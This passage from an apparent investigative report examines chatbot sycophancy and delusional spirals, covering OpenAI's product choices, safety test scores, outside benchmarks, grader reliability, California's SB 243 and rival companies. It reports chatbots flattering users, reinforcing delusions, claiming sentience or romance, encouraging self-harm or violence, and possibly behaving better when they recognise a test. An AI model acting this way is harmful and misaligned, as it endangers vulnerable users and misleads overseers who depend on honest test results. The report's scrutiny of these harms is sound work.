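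The order of events suggests that the advisers' warning was not the deciding reason. They objected unanimously in January, and OpenAI carried on. By then it had also heard internal criticism, including from Ryan Beiermeister, whom it dismissed that month. Its commercial situation changed later. By March OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding, and that week it listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks in a document for investors.

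But the commercial reasons are connected to the safety ones. Investors saw a threat to OpenAI's reputation because people had died after long conversations with ChatGPT and the age check let teenagers through. So the warnings probably mattered, but only once the harms had become a business risk. A harm that hadn't led to lawsuits might not have had the same effect.

Outsiders will be able to check OpenAI's stated reason. If it launches adult mode after publishing the long-term research, the explanation was probably sincere. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. OpenAI did release its version for teenagers in August, which relies on the same kind of age prediction. Experts complained that the company had published no error rates for it, according to the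 Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal.

### Engagement first, or safety with user choice

Critics and defenders of OpenAI can each explain these decisions coherently. Critics can say that the company puts engagement first and gives up usage only when it has little to lose or when lawsuits and investors make keeping that usage more expensive. Defenders can say that it protects people from serious harm and otherwise lets adults have what they ask for.

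| What OpenAI did | Engagement first | Safety with user choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gave GPT-4o back to paying users | Fits | Fits |
| Tied its future to usage | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Overrode users' choice of model in sensitive chats | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Kept GPT-5 as the default | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Retired GPT-4o at 0.1% of users | Fits | Fits |
| Set a date for adult mode before its age check worked | Fits | Fits poorly |
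| Shelved adult mode | Fits if it expected little gain | Fits |

OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o got the most attention, but it doesn't show whether the company was respecting customers' wishes or trying to retain them, because giving customers what they want does both. Its later decision to retire the model doesn't settle the question either. By then OpenAI had little to lose, and retiring the model took a choice away from the few adults who still wanted it.

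The defenders' best evidence is that OpenAI overrode users' choices in sensitive chats. This annoyed loyal, paying customers in the conversations they cared about, and OpenAI already knew how loudly they could protest. But fear of further lawsuits could also explain the decision, and the timing fits. Keeping GPT-5 as the default is also fairly strong evidence, at least from October onwards, when Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. However, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at tasks such as coding, which gave OpenAI another reason to keep it.

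The adult mode announcement is the best evidence for the critics. Respect for adults' choices can justify overruling a council that objects to erotica, but not promising a December launch before the system for keeping children out was finished. A company that put safety first would have asked its new advisers before telling the public. The defenders can fairly reply that OpenAI never launched with that error rate.

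The version of ChatGPT for teenagers is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) also argues that if OpenAI can switch off harmful features for teenagers, it is choosing to leave them on for adults. Adults may want to discuss violence or read explicit scenes, so the argument doesn't fit every restriction. It is stronger for false signs of affection, because an adult who believes them hasn't chosen to be misled.

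In its latest change to ChatGPT's tone, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind the free and cheapest plans to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on the company's mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7 out of 100, and on the hardest health questions from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI accepted these worse results along with the plainer tone, whereas in April 2025 it had kept a flattering model partly to preserve its gains in maths and coding.

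The update may not have reduced usage, however. Answers to the health questions were about 12% shorter, which makes them cheaper to produce, and many people prefer short replies. OpenAI published no figures on how much the flattery fell or whether people came back less often.

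## Whether the models got better

If OpenAI's work on flattery and delusions succeeded, its newer models should handle difficult conversations better than its older ones. Outsiders can test this without internal documents, because anyone can open an account and talk to a model. But the results also depend on which conversations and model version the testers used, and on who graded the replies.

A fair test would give an old and a new model the same conversations, chosen before anyone knew how either would answer. People would mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The conversations would be long, as delusional spirals are, and the company wouldn't have trained on them. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers who have audited its models have done all of this in one test.

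### The October 2025 figures

The most quoted numbers are OpenAI's own estimates. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, each 0.15% group has about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the three percentages can't be added to get a total.

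OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results a lot. In a made-up example, suppose that 400,000 users (0.05%) show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's software recognises 90% of them, or 360,000. If the software also wrongly flags one in every 4,000 of the other users, it adds 200,000 false alarms, for a total of 560,000, or 0.07%. Halving the false alarms would lower the published figure by 18% without helping any users. OpenAI does say that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Reporters easily drop that uncertainty. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.07% of users "show signs of psychosis or mania", without the word "possible".

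OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for October 2025 can't show whether the models got better, because the company gave no earlier figure. The rate would have halved if it was 0.14% in April, when the flattering HH update was live, but more than doubled if it was 0.03%.

The estimate can't show whether ChatGPT made these people ill either, since some of them would be ill without a chatbot. To learn whether ChatGPT increases the number of people affected, OpenAI could compare groups who got different models in an A/B test. It could also check whether the rate among the same users changed after 3 October, when it updated its default model to respond better to people in distress.

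Steven Adler argued that people deserve "more than just a company's word" that it has fixed safety problems, Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. He called on OpenAI to publish figures like these regularly. Regular figures would show a trend only if OpenAI measured the same thing each time, and it has said that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable. OpenAI could make them comparable by also running each new method on a sample of old conversations, as statistical offices do when they revise national income. Its safety reports for GPT-5.1, in November 2025, and for its August 2026 models include test scores on mental health but no new estimate of how many users are in trouble.

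### How much the October model improved

In October, OpenAI reported a 65% to 80% fall in rule-breaking replies in ChatGPT's recent traffic. To measure the improvement, it also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies from new and old models, and used automatic graders to mark replies to more than 1,000 especially hard conversations on each subject.

| Subject | Fall in bad replies, rated by clinicians | Fall in ChatGPT traffic | Fall on the hard conversations |
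|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | About 80% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the pass rates that OpenAI published. On delusions and mania, for instance, the pass rate rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%.

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every row, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o and the other two columns compare it with the GPT-5 of August 2025. GPT-5 was supposed to be safer than GPT-4o, so the comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger improvement. The clinicians may have been stricter or seen different conversations.

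Another likely reason is that OpenAI built the hard test from cases "in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". Some of those responses were bad by chance, so a model would probably do better on the same cases a second time even if it hadn't improved. The old model's 27% is low partly because of how the cases were chosen, and this makes the new model's gain look bigger.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the tests for delusions and emotional reliance didn't exist when the August model launched, and the company ran them on it afterwards. The launch came three months after OpenAI had promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The October update slightly reduced the share of questions GPT-5 answered correctly on a factual test, from 46% to 44%.

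The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. So a pass rate of 97% on emotional reliance means that an automatic grader judged 97% of replies to follow OpenAI's written rules, and a panel of experts would probably have been more divided. Still, clinicians disliked 39% to 52% fewer replies than before, which is a substantial improvement, and these figures depend least on OpenAI's own software.

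### Scores since October 2025

The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, was slightly worse. OpenAI released it in November and described it as more conversational. Its failure rate was 11.7% on the hard conversations about delusions and mania, up from 5.6% for the October model, and 5.5% on emotional reliance, up from 1.4%. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI calls these slight regressions and promises further work. It doesn't mention any score that would have stopped the launch.

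OpenAI also looked for bad replies to real users during the A/B test of GPT-5.1. It saw a slight improvement on mental health and a slight worsening on emotional reliance, but said it had little confidence in either result because bad replies are extremely rare and A/B tests are relatively small. The same problem would have hidden serious harm in the trial of HH.

The November document also shows how much a test can change. In October, OpenAI reported that the August model passed 50.7% of the conversations on emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, it reported 68.8% for the same model in the same category. Comparing the October figure for the old model with the November figure for a new one would overstate the new model's improvement by 18 points because the test changed.

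One result there casts some doubt on OpenAI's practice of sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. GPT-5's reasoning version passed 46.6% of the hard conversations about delusions and mania. That was better than the August default model's 25.1%, but only about half the score of the default model after the October update.

By 2026 OpenAI had moved to a more demanding test, in which another model plays a person in distress, reacts to each reply and tries to draw out a bad one. Graders then check every reply in the conversation. The scores in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for two models that were added to ChatGPT on 6 August.

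| Model | Bad replies per 1,000: mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 16 | 13 | 184 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 4 | 35 | 161 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 19 | 12 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 9 | 11 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 19 | 39 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 23 | 35 | 89 |

The June update cut bad replies about self-harm by more than three quarters, and two months later GPT-5.6 Sol tripled them. OpenAI released Sol even though it considers this increase statistically significant, unlike Sol's results on the other two subjects. OpenAI said in its defence that it had seen no increase in bad replies during trials with real users, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. But it had said the year before that these trials are too small to measure such rare replies well, so the lack of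 an increase is weak reassurance.

Sol was also better in other ways. It made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's tests, and it did much better on hard medical questions. Releasing it resembled OpenAI's return to GG in April 2025.

A model's score per reply can also look better than its results over whole conversations. Sol gave 19 bad replies per 1,000 on mental health, a pass rate of 98.1%. If bad replies came at random, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 32% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.981²⁰). In practice, bad replies probably cluster in a few conversations, which would mean fewer people affected but worse spirals for them.

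OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on every safety test. Sol's self-harm results had just declined, so matching them would not be enough to recover June's result. Astra did improve significantly on new tests in which a user's plans for self-harm or violence become clear only from the conversation as a whole. These tests are closer to real cases.

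Less flattery doesn't guarantee a better score on mental health, as the October 2026 update to the free version showed.

### Tests with simulated users

When Adler asked in May 2025 whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed now", outsiders had no standard way to find out. That August, an independent researcher, Sam Paech, published Spiral-Bench, which became the template for several later tests.

Spiral-Bench starts from 30 opening messages in six groups, such as mania and psychosis, conspiracies, and theories the user is developing. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" who talks to the chatbot for 20 turns. GPT-5 then grades every reply for four good behaviours (pushing back, calming things down, steering towards safer subjects and suggesting outside help) and five bad ones (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion, harmful advice and claims to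 be conscious). The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points in the first results, and the lowest score it mentioned was 22.4.

The result is open to objection because GPT-5 was the judge and also came out near the top. It also depends on the character that Kimi K2 plays. Tim Hua's *AI induced psychosis* (2025) describes a model that did badly on Spiral-Bench but well with the simulated patients Hua had written. The model probably responded badly to one type of person, which neither test alone could have revealed.

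Researchers have since tried to make the simulated users more realistic. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues collected 40 sources, including news reports, court filings and clinical case reports, on people whose delusions grew as they talked with a chatbot. They used these to write 30 characters. Ten fall in love with the chatbot, eleven come to believe it is conscious or godlike, and nine think they have a divine mission.

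Test results can also depend on which model plays the user. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for flattery in conversations of several turns, reports an experiment in which three chatbots each talked to three simulated users, the strongest played by GPT-6 Astra. The rate of flattery hardly changed with the model playing the user. One chatbot's rate stayed between 38% and 42%. But on the benchmark's other measure, failures rose steeply when a stronger model played the user, partly because that model kept bringing up the user's hurt feelings until a detached reply became a clear failure. A company could therefore improve its score on such a measure by testing with a weaker model in the user's role.

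### Testing the product people use

Most of these tests use the developer version of the model, because a program can then run thousands of conversations cheaply. People who confide in ChatGPT use the website or the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the website with the developer version. They ran 14 of the Spiral-Bench openings on GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both, for 56 conversations of 20 turns. Research assistants at Princeton pasted each message into the website by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for four good and four bad behaviours, rating each one's strength from 1 to 3.

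On the website, human graders found about three times as much bad behaviour per reply in GPT-4o as in GPT-5. This is good independent evidence that the change of model in August 2025 helped users. But GPT-5 was only slightly better on the good behaviours, and the graders still noted nearly one instance of flattery per reply, counting stronger flattery more heavily.

The difference between the two models was larger in the developer version. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly there as on the website and suggested outside help only a fortieth as often, while GPT-5 behaved better there than on the website. A researcher who tested only the developer version would therefore have overstated how much OpenAI had improved the product. OpenAI presents the two developer models as matching what ChatGPT's users get, so the differences between the developer version and the website are hard to explain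 unless the website's instructions or filters have a large effect.

The website suggested outside help about equally often on both models, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is better for someone who is getting worse. But in one conversation that would score well for suggesting help, the simulated user said it was calling a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, then that it was at the hospital, and GPT-5 kept chatting encouragingly as if all this were plausible.

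Kirgis and colleagues also compared their results from early October with Paech's from mid-August, using the same openings and the developer version of the chat model. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October the proportions had reversed. They rightly treat this as a warning that audits go out of date within weeks. But OpenAI released its update for people in distress on 3 October, and its own tests show a big improvement between the same two versions. If the update had reached the developer version by the time of the October tests, the reversal is the best outside confirmation that the update worked.

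The August result is also a reason to be cautious about GPT-5's score of more than 86 on Spiral-Bench. That score probably came from a different version of GPT-5 than the chat model that behaved so badly, which was the one most people were using.

The watchdog group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford made their own comparison in October 2025, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. They found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, and that it gave advice suited to the person's condition where an older model might only have recommended a crisis line. But it didn't detect harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

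### Replaying real spirals

Twenty turns may take half an hour, but Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours. The closest thing to a test on conversations like his began with chat logs that Moore and colleagues had collected from 19 users. They sorted the messages using a list of 28 behaviours. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Such messages, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

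These logs can't show whether newer models are safer, because nearly 90% of the chatbot's messages came from GPT-4o. The researchers next gave the same conversations to other models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from 18 of the users, most of them about 20 messages long. For each user message, the model being tested saw the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. When it moved on to the next user message, the conversation it saw contained the original chatbot's reply instead of its own. An automatic grader checked the tested models' replies for 16 behaviours.

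| Share of replies that were | In the original chats | From GPT-4o, replayed | From GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or claiming a relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping the user do harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

The rate of delusional replies fell by about 71 percentage points between the original chats and GPT-5.4. But it also fell by 36 points when GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, answered the same messages again. The researchers had picked out the worst passages, so a second attempt was likely to go better. The fair comparison is between the two replayed models, and GPT-5.4 gave about two thirds fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 also discouraged users from violence or self-harm in 63.2% of the cases that called for it, compared with 25% in the original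 chats.

The record on flattery is less impressive. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the earlier GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5.4 only brought the rate back to about where it had been. Delusional replies also rose at first, from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o, but with GPT-5.4 the rate fell well below GPT-4 Turbo's.

In a replayed transcript, a model has to continue a conversation in which "it" has already agreed that the user is a prophet, though GPT-5.4 might never have said so if it had been there from the beginning. The test therefore measures how well a model gets out of a spiral more than how likely it is to start one. The replays also leave out ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and its hidden instructions. The researchers say this may be another reason why GPT-4o looked better in the replay. If so, the test understates how badly the real product can behave.

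The chatbots did worse on most measures when conversations were longer. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before each stretch of conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They estimated that every 100 extra messages raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and that of romantic replies by about 6, but made no clear difference to flattery. These effects remained after they accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

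OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI tested its models on conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, and refusing a clear request is easier than noticing that a user has stopped making plans for next month after 300 messages.

### Graders, and models that recognise a test

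People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so nearly all of these results depend on one model grading another. Moore and colleagues checked their automatic grader against human labels on 560 messages. It matched the labels 77.9% of the time, compared with about 49% if it had guessed at the same overall rates. On a scale from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect agreement, it scored 57%. Human graders' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 61% on a similar scale. The grader in that check was a Gemini model. DelusionEval used GPT-5.1, so an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models there.

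A grader that makes mistakes at the same rate on every model shrinks the measured differences between models but doesn't create any. It could easily hide a drop from 12% to 10%, but it couldn't produce a false drop from 50% to 16%. A grader that favors the style of models from its own family is a bigger problem. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that this had affected their main results, which stayed the same whether people or GPT-5 did the grading. Their two human graders agreed with GPT-5 more than they agreed with each other.

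A single score hides these uncertainties. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a colour scale from red to green and an "AI Nutrition Label" for parents, teachers and policymakers. The paper includes an analysis of how much the scores depend on the grader and on how each part is weighted, but parents who read only the label won't know how close a green model came to yellow.

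Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. DelusionEval replaced real names with invented ones to protect users, and the replacements sometimes included full names and professional titles, which look strange in an intimate chat. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limits of its evidence that Astra is well aligned, and adds that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It's not clear how much this matters for conversations about delusions. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's simulations than with real users, the opposite of what one would expect if it behaved better when tested.

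A company can also train its model on the test, or on very similar conversations, without meaning to cheat. OpenAI says that its simulated users have "enabled continued improvements in safety performance", so it evidently uses the results to improve the model. That's sensible, but after a few rounds the score mostly measures how well the model handles those simulated users. When OpenAI tested Astra against attacks meant to trick it into dangerous answers, half of the attacks in each test came from an attacking model that it hadn't used in training. It could do the same with simulated users in distress.

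If outsiders keep a test private, nobody else can check it. Spiral-Bench's opening messages and grading rules are public, so any company could now train its model to pass the test. A result from August 2025 is therefore stronger evidence than the same result today.

### What the law makes companies report

California passed SB 243, a law on chatbots and suicide, in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, defined broadly as systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, but excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. ChatGPT probably fits the definition,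 because many people use it for company, but a lawyer could argue that it's a general tool.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret. If 100,000 users are suicidal and a chatbot recognises half of them, the company reports 50,000 referrals. If the chatbot improves and recognises 80%, the company reports 80,000 and looks worse. One person may also receive ten referrals in a night. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, which readers need to know to compare a small company with a large one.

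SB 243 also leaves out most of this kind of harm. Companies don't have to report delusions, mania, emotional dependence, flattery or danger to other people, or how their models score on any test. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt someone, and that it may refer an imminent threat to the police. The law doesn't require OpenAI to report how often that happens. It also wouldn't have required the company to publish the 0.07% estimate, and doesn't require it to update the figure.

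## How other companies compare

OpenAI's competitors offer similar chatbots to many of the same people. Outsiders can compare these companies with OpenAI on how they earn money, what they measure, who can stop a launch, which tests they publish, and what they did after someone came to harm. There is less evidence about them than about OpenAI, and the type of evidence varies by company. It comes mostly from internal documents for Meta, former employees for xAI, lawsuits for Google and Character.AI, and the company's own research for Anthropic.

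### Meta

Meta earns almost all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so its revenue depends heavily on how much time people spend there. Its engineers have openly described training its AI characters to increase engagement.

In August 2025, Reuters reviewed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what to accept from the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters report carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They also let a chatbot make up a damaging story about a real person if it added that the story was untrue.

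Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The document warns that acceptable replies aren't necessarily ideal ones. Meta removed the passages about children only after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous. The company left other passages that Reuters had questioned unchanged and declined to release the new version.

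The published passages are about sex, race and violence, so they are only indirect evidence of how Meta treats flattery or delusions. They do show that approval by lawyers and an ethicist is a weak safeguard if none of them objects.

Other documents offer evidence of Meta's motives. Reuters reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told his team to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious versions seemed "boring", according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*. Court filings in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, unsealed in January 2026, also include a summary of a February 2024 meeting. According to the summary, quoted by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to allow adults "racier" conversations. In messages from March 2024, two employees wrote that he had rejected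 parental controls for the chatbots.

Neither document is in Zuckerberg's own words. Stone replied that they show him directing that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users. Both accounts could be accurate, since he could have forbidden explicit chats with minors and still refused to let parents turn the chatbots off. *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Meta announced a way for parents to do so in October 2025, 19 months after the employees' messages. *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex* (IBTimes UK) reports that Meta also paused teenagers' access to its AI companions worldwide while it built a new version. The pause is stronger evidence of concern because it meant giving up usage, though Meta was by then under pressure from lawmakers and the courts.

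### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is also built into his social network, X. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that in meeting after meeting in 2025, Musk championed a new metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok. The investigation is based on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Musk and xAI didn't answer the newspaper's questions.

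Allan Brooks used ChatGPT for 14 hours a day. He counted as one daily user, but he would have added 50,400 active seconds a day, as much as 840 people who each stayed for a minute. A company that tries to raise active seconds has a direct reason to want very long conversations, which is where delusional spirals happen.

xAI also wrote down its wish to hold users. The reporters obtained and verified the hidden instructions for Grok's companions, which are characters with personalities of their own. One, an anime-style woman called Ani, was to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. The instructions for another asked for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and a third was to offer a question or a story whenever the conversation stalled. Florida's lawyers have produced nothing this explicit about ChatGPT. But the instructions cover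 only the companions, whose users have at least chosen a character, and they don't show whether ordinary Grok agrees with false beliefs more than its rivals do.

Two people told the reporters that xAI's safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That team worked on major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size, like that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, is weak evidence of how the company handled flattery. The small group of senior staff at xAI who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour is more relevant, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

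Other former employees have made broader accusations. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Devin Kim, an engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety concerns to its leaders, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports. Kim's claim is more useful than the anonymous remark because he is named and xAI's records could confirm or refute it. Like many founders, Musk has stressed speed. In a February 2026 staff meeting that was later published, he said, "What matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

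Around the New Year, Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI limited image generation to paying accounts, blocked some kinds of image in places where they are illegal, and began recruiting more safety staff. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that average daily downloads of Grok rose by 72% between December and the first 19 days of January. The scandal did not involve belief reinforcement, but anyone at xAI who looked only at usage figures would have thought the product was doing well.

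### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Former Google employees founded it, and Google later rehired them. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued both companies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She said he had become dependent on a Game of Thrones-themed chatbot that encouraged him to kill himself. Her lawyers called Google a "co-creator" because it contributed money, staff and technology. Google answered that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. The parties settled this case and four others in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). No jury will therefore decide in these cases whether Google shared responsibility, and the companies' internal records on them will probably stay private.

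In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. These conversations are its main product, so the company gave up more than OpenAI did with its break reminders. It announced the change only after several families had sued, but before it settled.

The company may not survive. In November 2026, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, by the commentator Brinsa, described a bankruptcy filing and a $10 million bid for a package that includes the app and its users' private chat histories. According to Brinsa, the sale depends on transferring those histories without asking users for consent again. This account comes from a single blog, which is weak evidence, but it cites a public filing.

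Joel Gavalas filed a suit in 2026 alleging that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drove his 36-year-old son Jonathan to suicide in October 2025 by acting out a romance with him as if it were sentient. Google says that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can suggest outside help and then carry on as before, as GPT-5 did in the Princeton test, which can undermine the referral.

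Gemini was also the chatbot that helped Brooks out of his spiral, so single cases can support opposite conclusions about the same product. Google has had fewer leaks than OpenAI, which may leave outsiders with less evidence for deciding which conclusion is right. Google's safety framework now covers manipulation, the closest it comes to this subject. But manipulation suggests a model that tries to change someone's mind, and a chatbot can reinforce a belief just by agreeing with the user.

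### Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than the others about its own chatbot's flattery. It had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI's failed update. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. An automatic classifier identified about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude flattered the user in 9% of these, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

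To explain why Claude was more sycophantic in relationship conversations, the researchers looked at user pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback were the only factor, the rate of sycophancy would be about 10.9% for relationships and 10.4% elsewhere. Most of the excess must have another cause, probably that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel.

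Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back, had Claude produce two replies to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade them against its written principles. It tested new models by giving them the opening of real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and also improved in other areas. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training, because many things change between models. Claude also graded the test, and using conversations that older models had handled badly favours any newer model, as in OpenAI's tests.

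Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that area had the most sycophantic conversations. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the sample, and roughly 1,100 of them were sycophantic, about a third of all sycophantic conversations. Counting conversations treats all flattery as equally harmful, though. People in delusional spirals often believe they have a divine mission or have awakened a conscious machine. A classifier might well label those conversations as spirituality, where Claude's rate of flattery was highest, so a company worried mainly about spirals might have started there.

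The newsletter theslowai describes another study, in which Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations for moments when Claude distorted what users believed, valued or did. The conversations that users rated highest were the most likely to contain such moments. So Anthropic would face the same temptation as OpenAI if it trained Claude on users' approval. It deserves some credit for publishing the finding.

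Anthropic's broader commitments have held up less well. It had pledged to unilaterally pause development if its models became too dangerous to handle safely. In the 2026 version of its safety policy, it promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of the Index's reviewers wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and another noted the lack of an independent audit. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened similar pledges, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. Although Anthropic's pledge concerned catastrophic risks and had no bearing on how Claude talks to lonely people, the change shows that the company will revise a safety promise when keeping it could mean falling behind.

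### Comparing the answers

| Company | Main income | Known measure of use | Who can stop a launch | Published tests | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Breadth and depth of use of AI characters | Unclear; the board has no stated power | Research on agreeable replies | Deleted rules, paused teenagers' access |
| xAI | Subscriptions and advertising | User active seconds | No defined authority | Some, with "gaping holes" | Restricted images, recruited safety staff |
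| Google | Advertising | Internal targets not known | Unclear | Safety reports on its models | Settled the Character.AI suits |
| Character.AI | Subscriptions and advertising | Not known | Not known | Not known | Settled, barred minors from open-ended chat |
| Anthropic | Businesses and subscribers | Not known | Its framework names a responsible officer | Sycophancy rates in real conversations | Retrained Claude after its own study |

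The answers on stopping a launch come mostly from the Index's reading of frameworks for catastrophic risks, so they don't show who, if anyone, could stop an update because it flatters people.

Microsoft is hard to compare with these five. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother has sued both Microsoft and OpenAI, but Microsoft has no grade in the Index. Its shorter record doesn't mean it handles the problem better.

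The absence of a leak is strong evidence of good priorities only if bad priorities would probably have led to one. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to have good or bad priorities. If 30% of companies with bad priorities and 10% of those with good ones would have a leak, the absence of one lowers the chance of bad priorities only from 50% to about 44%. If reporters and lawyers were watching so closely that 90% of the bad companies would have a leak, and still 10% of the good ones, the absence of one would lower that chance to 10%. OpenAI has had something like the second level of attention, with dozens of employees talking to one newspaper alone, but most other companies haven't.

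Companies can also discourage leaks. The Index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from disparaging the company. They found that only two of the nine companies they graded, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy.

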